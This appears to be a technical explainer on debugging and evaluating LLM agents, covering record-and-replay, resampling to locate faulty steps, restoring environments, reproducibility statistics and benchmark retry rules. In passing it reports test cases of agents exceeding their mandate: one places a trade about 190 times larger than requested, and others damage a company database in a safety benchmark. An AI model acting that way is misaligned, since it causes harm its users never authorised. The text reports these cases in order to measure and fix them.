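A plain transcript of the conversation leaves out other important details. In one of Jarmak's examples, an agent appears to send the same payment instruction twice. The two messages could mean two payments, or one payment recorded twice. To tell which, the program has to record separately when it sent the request, when the service accepted it and when the result was stored. In another of Jarmak's examples, an agent creates a support ticket and its worker crashes. Separate records would contain the request and the ticket's number but no stored result, so an engineer would know exactly what was missing.

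Storing every context in full takes a lot of space, because an agent usually resends the whole conversation at each step. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the contexts total about 1.3 million tokens, although only 50,000 are distinct. A program can avoid the repetition by storing each piece once, along with a list of the pieces in each context.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system for recording and replaying agent runs. Recording adds only about 23 microseconds to each model call, tool call or routing decision. The system stores the input, the output and details such as the model version and sampling settings. It removes secrets before saving anything, because the recorded prompts and tool arguments may contain passwords or personal data.

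### When a recording stops being valid evidence

A recorded answer is a sample from the model's output distribution under the old context. If a developer adds a line to the refund agent's prompt telling it to look up the order before escalating a case, and then replays a recorded failure, the agent will escalate the case again. The replay returns the recorded answer without calling the model, so it doesn't test the new prompt. Changing the model, temperature or tool descriptions also makes the recorded answers invalid.

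The recording remains useful for testing code that takes the recorded outputs as its input. A developer can run chosen parts of the agent live with new code and take the rest from the recording, which Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay. In one of their test cases, the request was to trade about $1,000 worth of shares, but the agent called the trading tool with a quantity of 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. After adding a limit to the tool, a developer can replay the recorded call and check that the tool now blocks the order.

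But once the tool blocks the order, the model's next recorded answer no longer applies because it was a response to a completed sale, so Chronicle runs the second model call live as well. In general, a change invalidates every later result that depends on it. Jarmak suggests linking each recorded result to its inputs so that software can identify which results to discard. The changed run should also form a separate branch so that it does not overwrite the evidence of the original failure.

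Chawla and Koul tested their method by making 192 small alterations to the corrected tools in six cases. Tests that ran the tool live detected 51, while tests that took every result from the recording detected none because they never ran the altered code. No undetected alteration allowed the recorded unsafe action through, but 110 of them could not have been detected with these recordings because they made no difference on the recorded input. A test built from a single incident checks only the situation in that incident. The models in these cases were simulated, so the results do not show how the tests would behave when a live model gives varying answers.

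A recording can go out of date within one step. *The Replay Gap* (2026) examined what happens when a different model takes over partway through an agent's run. After an early switch, the agent's next action differed from the original in 74% of runs in one direction of the switch and 77% in the other, compared with 35% and 6% in control runs. Anyone who used the old recording to evaluate the new model would have judged 92–97% of its later decisions against a situation that never arose.

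Some systems detect such mismatches. In Temporal, changing a workflow's code during a run can make the code incompatible with the run's history and cause errors. If the errors persist, Temporal advises developers to roll back the change and add a version check before trying again. Conductor gives every run a fixed copy of the task list it started with. Chronicle reports an error if the new code makes more or fewer calls than the recording contains, but not if it makes the same number in a different order. Replay never calls the hosted model, so a change to the model causes no error. To detect one, the developer has to compare the recorded model version with the current one.

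### Finding the faulty step by resampling

A recording shows every step of a failed run but not which step caused the failure. An agent may misread a file early and get the first error message much later. To find the cause, a developer can restart the agent from successive points in the failed run, generate many continuations from each, and look for the point where the success rate falls.

Let hₜ be the history of the run after t steps, and V(hₜ) the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from there. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the drop at step t as:

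Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

V starts at the agent's ordinary success rate on the task and ends at zero if the run fails. In a failed run, the drops in V therefore add up to that success rate, and each drop is the part lost at that step. A negative drop means that the agent partly recovered.

Suppose a coding agent fails after 40 steps. At step 12, it opened a file and decided that the file contained the bug. A developer generates 20 continuations from just before this step and 20 from just after it. The model samples a new step 12 in each of the first 20, and 16 succeed. The other 20 all keep the recorded step 12, and only 5 succeed.

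With so few runs, the true success rates could be quite different from 80% and 25%. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for a proportion p measured over n runs:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The results are:

| Restart point | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 12 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
| After step 12 | 5 of 20 | 25% | 11–47% |

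The intervals do not overlap, and a standard method of combining them gives a drop of between 24 and 73 percentage points. Step 12 therefore almost certainly reduced the agent's chance of success, though by how much is uncertain. It did not make failure inevitable, since five continuations recovered from it. Had the developer generated only five continuations from each point, with four successes before the step and one after it, the intervals would have been 38–96% and 4–62%, which overlap so much that the step might have made no difference.

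Twenty continuations may be enough to test a step that the developer already suspects. Searching the whole run for the largest drop in success rate needs more from each point, because some drops appear by chance. If the true success rate is 50% at two neighbouring points, the measured rate will fall by 25 percentage points or more 23% of the time with eight continuations from each, and about 3% of the time with 32 from each.

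A developer also has to compare neighbouring restart points, because restarting from any early step may rescue the run. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that resampling one step also resamples everything after it. If the agent restarts from step 3, many continuations will avoid the mistake at step 12, which makes step 3 look harmful even if nothing was wrong with it. Shah therefore looks for the latest step where resampling still improves the outcome.

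Sometimes a run fails only because the agent made two separate mistakes, and correcting either one would have prevented the failure. Shah divides responsibility between such steps with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's effect over different combinations of the other steps. In one simulated failure of this kind, the two faulty steps received shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step received almost none. Shah tested the method only on simulations where the cause was known in advance.

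### What resampling found in coding agents

Shen and colleagues applied resampling to real software issues from SWE-bench Verified. They ran Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, eight times on each of 150 issues, and studied 47 failed runs on issues that the agent sometimes solved. For each failed run, they first generated eight continuations at every fifth step, or every tenth later in the run. They then located the largest drops in success rate more precisely and generated up to 32 continuations on either side. This took an average of 331 continuations per failed run, including some that tested other models' assessments.

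In 17 of the 47 runs, at least half of the decline in success came from a single drop. In the other 30, the decline was more gradual. The largest drop usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. The step that caused it was most often an ordinary read. In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and then focused on the wrong class. Nine of the 32 continuations started before that step succeeded, compared with none of the 32 started after it.

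Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in the transcript of each failed run, and only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop in success rate. When the researchers generated continuations from before and after each marked step, the success rate did not fall for 66% of the marks. The two newest models also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A convincing explanation of a failure may therefore point to a step that did not affect the outcome.

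Resampling does not reliably identify the exact step where the success rate drops most. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found that step only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. Shen and colleagues could more confidently identify a point of no return, after which the upper limit of the estimated success rate stayed below 15%. They found one in all 47 runs, at a median of six steps after the largest drop.

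A developer may only need to know roughly where the run went wrong. For 30 of the runs, Shen and colleagues calculated the earliest point at which a fresh start was clearly better than continuing. New runs limited to the steps remaining at that point succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. Finding such points takes too much computation for ordinary use, but it can be worthwhile for a failure that keeps recurring.

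### What has to be restored before resampling

Restarting an agent partway through a task requires restoring the files, databases and services to their state at that point, with a separate copy for each continuation. Restarting the Denver agent 20 times from just before the reservation, with a live connection to the airline, could book 20 more seats. For this reason, Shah excludes tools with real side effects and uses simulated ones.

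Shen and colleagues rebuilt each environment by rerunning the recorded commands in a new container, then compared the outputs and changed files with the recording. This worked for 70 of 94 runs (74%). They excluded the other 24 because some commands printed different values each time. Their findings may not apply to agents in less predictable environments.

A restored environment can look identical to the original and still behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. They continued from each state with a fixed program, so no variation came from a model. When they restored the states with the correct seed, the tools behaved differently from the original run in 9 of 24 cases at a 5% failure rate and 20 of 24 at a 20% failure rate. The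 saved states did not include how many random numbers the environment had already used, and the differences all disappeared when the environment also resumed from the same point in the random number sequence.

Five restored copies of each state agreed with one another in all 24 cases, so only a comparison with the original run revealed the error. The shared seed would also cause a problem for resampling, because the same tool failures would occur in every continuation. A developer should restore the exact random state to reproduce the original run, but give each continuation its own seed when estimating a success rate.

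*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) found similar problems in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Without calling a model, Liu and Lu reran the code that agents had written in 71 failed runs. With the original settings, 42 runs matched the recording in their printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random numbers before every interaction, 68 did. Most of the additional matches had previously differed only in printed text, such as the expiry times of login tokens. These differences matter little when the recorded code runs regardless, but a live agent would have this text in its context and might act on it.

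One AppWorld case shows how hidden state can affect a continuation. Two restored copies passed all the checks, but one had received the same login token every time it logged in, and the other had received 20 different ones. Liu and Lu then logged out and tried to use the first token to create a playlist. The app rejected the request in the copy with a single token, but in the other copy the token still worked and the app created the playlist.

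Hosted models may also limit where a developer can restart a run. The program can resend the recorded conversation up to the end of any step and ask for a new answer, if the same model version is still available. It may not be able to restart from the middle of an answer, because the interface may accept only complete messages or hide the model's reasoning. In that case, if the agent went wrong halfway through a long chain of reasoning, the developer can find the step that contains the error but not the sentence. With an open-weight model, a developer can restart generation at any token.

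Limits on the length of a run can also distort the results. Shen and colleagues allowed 100 steps in total, so a continuation from step 60 had only 40 left. They found that 31% of all continuations failed after using up their remaining steps. They repeated part of the test on ten runs, giving every continuation the full 100 steps. The largest drop stayed within three steps of its earlier position in only six of those runs. Some late drops occur because the agent is running out of steps, even if it has made no new mistake.

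### Testing a fix for an intermittent fault

Once the developer has found a likely cause and changed the prompt or program, a few successful runs can easily give a false impression that the change worked. If a fault appears in a share q of runs and the change has no effect, the chance of n clean runs in a row is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

For a fault that appears in 30% of runs, five clean runs occur 0.7⁵, or 17%, of the time with no fix at all. Eight occur 5.8% of the time. Nine are needed to bring the chance below 5%. Rarer faults need many more:

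| Share of runs with the fault | Chance of five clean runs without a fix | Clean runs needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

These numbers hold only if the developer knows the original fault rate. If the 30% comes from three failures in ten runs, its 95% interval is 11–60%. At a true rate of 11%, the developer would need 26 clean runs.

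Trying several changes makes a lucky result more likely. If a developer tests four useless changes with five runs each, the chance that at least one of them produces five clean runs is 1 − (1 − 0.17)⁴, or about 52%. With nine runs for each change, the chance of at least one clean set falls to 15%. The same selection occurs when a program retries until a check passes, except that here the developer is selecting among possible fixes.

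Nine clean runs also cannot distinguish a complete fix from a partial one. If the change reduced the fault rate from 30% to 15%, nine clean runs would still occur 23% of the time. The probability that the change worked also depends on how often the developer's attempted fixes normally work. If only one in ten does, a change that passes nine clean runs still has a 27% chance of having done nothing, even though an ineffective change would pass all nine less than 5% of the time.

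Restarting from a recorded point where the fault is common can reduce the number of runs needed to test a fix. In the example, 75% of continuations from just after step 12 failed. If this is the true rate, three clean continuations are enough to bring the chance of an ineffective fix passing by luck below 5%. The change must be able to take effect after the restart point, so a new instruction meant to prevent the mistake at step 12 has to be tested from an earlier step. The recorded history also comes from the old prompt, so the developer should confirm the result with complete new runs.

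The developer should rerun the old version alongside the changed one, because the provider may have changed the model since the original failure. Suppose the old version fails in 6 of 20 new runs and the changed version in none of 20. If the change made no difference, all six failures would occur in the old version's runs only about 1% of the time. If neither version fails, something other than the developer's change may have removed the fault.

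In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use a similar control to test a model's proposed correction to a single action in a failed run. They restore the environment, substitute the new action and let the original agent continue five times. They also do this with the original action at the same point. The correction's score is the difference between the two success rates. If four of the five continuations succeed with the new action and two of the five succeed with the original, the success rates are 80% and 40%, so the correction scores 40 percentage points.

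## Reproducing measurements of agents that vary between runs

A correction may not be an improvement even if it succeeds in four of five continuations and the original action succeeds in only two of five. If both actions had a 60% chance of success, a gap at least this large would appear in about a third of such comparisons. Researchers who compare whole agents have the same problem, and another team that repeats their test will get different numbers. Whether the second result counts as a reproduction of the first depends on what has to stay the same.

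### Three standards of reproducibility

The strictest standard of reproduction requires a second team to get identical outputs, token for token. A weaker standard requires the same distribution of outcomes. Individual runs may differ, but the success rate and its spread must stay within a margin the researchers chose in advance. The third standard requires the same conclusion. The scores may change, but the new data must support the same claim, such as that agent A solves more tasks than agent B.

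| Standard | Model | Environment | Record | With a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical outputs | The same weights, arithmetic and random numbers | The same starting state and tool replies | Every input, setting and seed | Usually only by replaying stored outputs |
| Same distribution | The same version and settings | The same tasks and limits, reset before each run | Results of many runs, and the margin | Only while the provider serves that version unchanged |
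| Same conclusion | May differ if the claim covers other models | May differ if the claim covers other environments | The exact claim and the rules of analysis | Often, if the difference is large |

*Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends stating the standard of reproducibility and its test before the run. It requires identical outputs only for tasks such as tracing bugs and auditing, and uses statistical agreement for research claims. Statistical agreement is the kind of stability that Joshi and colleagues prefer to exact repeatability.

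The margin determines how much meeting the second standard proves. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) suggests, as one example, that a replication should fall within two standard deviations of the reported mean. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a replication can differ from that mean by up to 3 points. A single run of a model that had become 2 points worse would still have about a 75% chance of passing.

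Some conclusions from a study may be reproducible while others are not. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt, then repeated the ranking on random resamples of the prompts. The least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the resamples, but the top two each kept its place in only 68%. Using another reasonable rule for combining repeated measurements changed the results for four of the eight models. The data therefore show which model is least consistent, but not which is most consistent.

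### When the model changes or disappears

Sarkar took these measurements between May 30 and June 11, 2026. On July 15 the provider withdrew four of the eight models, so nobody can repeat the study as designed. Sarkar could still recalculate most of the results from 293 saved raw outputs. Saved outputs let other researchers check the analysis, but not whether the model would produce similar outputs again.

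Providers can also change a model without withdrawing it. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) recommends requesting a fixed version such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, because a provider can switch a general name such as gpt-4o to a newer model. The provider can still change the server that runs a fixed version.

Researchers can keep a comparison of two agents fair by alternating their runs, so that any change affects both, but the scores may still be different next month. To keep the scores reproducible for years, researchers need an open-weight model and a copy of its software.

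### How much single runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their 12 set-ups ten times. The gap between a set-up's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run. The standard deviation between runs, s, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce s for any of the six combinations of model and scaffold.

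Much of this spread follows from the tasks themselves. If the agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, and the N tasks are independent, then:

s = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

A task that the agent always or never solves adds nothing to s, and one it solves half the time adds the most. With the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, s cannot exceed about 2.2 points. If s were 1.5 points with 500 tasks, it would be about 3.4 with 100 tasks of the same mix of difficulty.

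An agent's total score can stay about the same between runs even when its results on many individual tasks change. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of agents that build websites, two equivalent sets of first attempts at temperature zero gave different results on 113 of 980 tasks. If changes in both directions are equally likely, they mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by only about 1.1 percentage points. But one project's score fell from 30% to zero, so a developer interested in that project would have reached opposite conclusions from the two runs.

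### Choosing the number of runs

Suppose researchers run each of two agents n times and compare their average scores. The standard error of the difference is s√(2/n). To count as significant at the 5% level, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing this test (80% power), the true difference d must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/n)

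Solving for n gives the number of runs needed for each agent:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s²/d²

With s at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 8.8 runs, which rounds up to 9. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues give these results for the lowest, median and highest s they observed:

| Difference sought | s = 0.7 | s = 1.5 | s = 1.8 |
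|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

If two agents are run once each and the standard deviation between runs, s, is 1.5 points, an agent that is truly 2 points better still scores lower 17% of the time. An agent that is 1 point better scores lower 32% of the time.

The formula treats s as known, but researchers have to estimate it. An s of 1.5 points measured from ten runs has a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 2.7, so the number of runs needed to detect a 2-point difference could be from 5 to 30. The smallest entries in the table also require an estimate of s from earlier runs, since a single run gives no information about spread. More runs reduce only the uncertainty caused by variation between runs. They do not show whether the better agent would also do better on other tasks.

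Comparing methods that create agents takes more runs, because the method's own results vary. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied agent evolution, in which a program repeatedly proposes changes to an agent's prompts, memory or code and keeps those that score higher. Running the method twice produces two different agents. The variance of a score is then:

s² = σ² + τ²

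Here σ is the spread in results when researchers test the same agent repeatedly, and τ is the spread in true quality among the agents the method produces. Testing one evolved agent many times reduces only the σ² part, so researchers also have to repeat the evolution.

Across 171 published results, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Zeng and colleagues calculated that confirming such a lead would take about 5 runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench. None of the results included an estimate of variance, and only six averaged more than one run. On Terminal-Bench, comparing single runs would identify the best of four methods 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

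A few runs may be enough to get a good result from an agent but too few to compare agents reliably. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had three coding agents, each with two models, improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Comparisons based on three runs favoured the weaker pairing 28–44% of the time, and telling the agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Yet keeping the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the task's data rules, reliably produced a better program than a single attempt. The rejection step was important because the ten runs that broke the rules, out of 312, included the seven highest scores.

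Large differences are much easier to reproduce than small ones. *ComponentBench* (2026) tested four models twice on 278 computer-use tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 1.4% between runs, and the main rankings stayed the same because the gaps between models and methods were much larger.

### Retries inside the test harness

A test harness is the program that runs an agent on each task and records its score. It often retries failed attempts, and its retry rules affect what the score measures.

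Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give an explicit rule for reruns in *HippoCamp*, a benchmark of 581 questions about the files on three simulated personal computers. They rerun an attempt if the output is malformed or empty, a tool fails, or the attempt hits a hard time limit. A valid but wrong answer counts as a failure. Rerunning wrong answers as well would instead measure whether the agent can find the answer in several attempts with someone checking its work.

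Rerunning only invalid outputs can still change a ranking. Suppose agent A often fails to produce a usable answer, while agent B always produces one:

| | Correct | Wrong | Invalid | Score if invalid counts as failure | Score if rerun until valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Agent B | 55% | 45% | 0% | 55% | 55% |

B scores higher under the first rule, and A scores higher under the second. Either score may be useful, depending on whether the eventual user would rerun a broken answer. In the HippoCamp tests, the highest-scoring system, ChatGPT's agent mode, often produced incomplete outputs, so Yang and colleagues had to rerun it. Its score therefore depends more on the rule than a stable system's would.

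Other benchmarks have different rules for handling failed calls and invalid answers. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests models on particle physics software, excludes or repeats calls that fail because of the provider, but counts a malformed answer from a completed call as the model's failure, so the score still reflects the ability to follow a format. *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark on contributions to a mathematics library, shows models their invalid answer and the error, then allows up to two more attempts. Its coding agents get no such help from the harness and must correct their own errors within a single run.

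#### An audit of retry code

Researchers may not know all the retry rules in their own software. Khurdi read the code behind AgentRelBench, a test of whether agents damage a company database, and listed 76 places that handled errors, retries or missing values. The code in 27 of those places could hide an error from the agent, leave it out of the records, or both.

The most serious problem was in the harness that Khurdi had adopted from an earlier benchmark. After any error, the harness reran the whole task up to five times with a fresh seed and kept only the last attempt. Khurdi calls this "hidden resampling" and turned it off.

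On one task, Mistral Small did damage in 10 of 16 runs. Nine of those ten also ended in an error, so the old rule would have rerun them. If the reruns had behaved like the first attempts, the measured damage rate would have fallen from 63% to below 20%.

Khurdi found a second retry in the code that calls the model. This code tries each call up to three times. If the connection fails after the model has answered, the next attempt draws a fresh sample, and the harness does not record the attempts separately. Khurdi left this retry in place, arguing that it is part of the system under test, that it never chooses the better of two runs, and that a run still counts as an error if all three attempts fail.

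This argument is sound if the aim is to measure the agent together with its retry code, but weaker if the aim is to measure the model. Failures such as timeouts can depend on the model's answer, and without a record of the attempts, nobody can check how often this happened. A second team using a different client library would also be testing a slightly different system.

### What to report about retries

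A reader needs at least the following to interpret a score:

- which failures led to another attempt, and whether wrong or malformed answers were among them
- what the program repeated (the model call, the step or the whole task), and whether it reset the environment and removed the failed attempt from the context
- the maximum number of attempts at every level, including the client library
- which attempt counted
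- how many attempts the program repeated for each agent, and why
- how the score treated tasks that still had no valid result

Time limits and token caps belong in the same place, since they determine which attempts fail.

Some studies already report much of this. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists the timeouts and errors in its tests and keeps those tasks in the total. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) reports that three of 640 runs in one stage hit a local time limit and had to be rerun, and it identifies each one.

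The number of reruns also limits how much reruns could have changed the score. Three reruns in 640 can raise a success rate by at most 0.5 percentage points compared with counting those runs as failures. If a harness restarted 12 of 500 runs for agent A and 3 of 500 for agent B, the restarts could have added up to 2.4 points to A's score and 0.6 to B's. They could therefore explain all of a 1-point lead for A, but not all of a 5-point lead.
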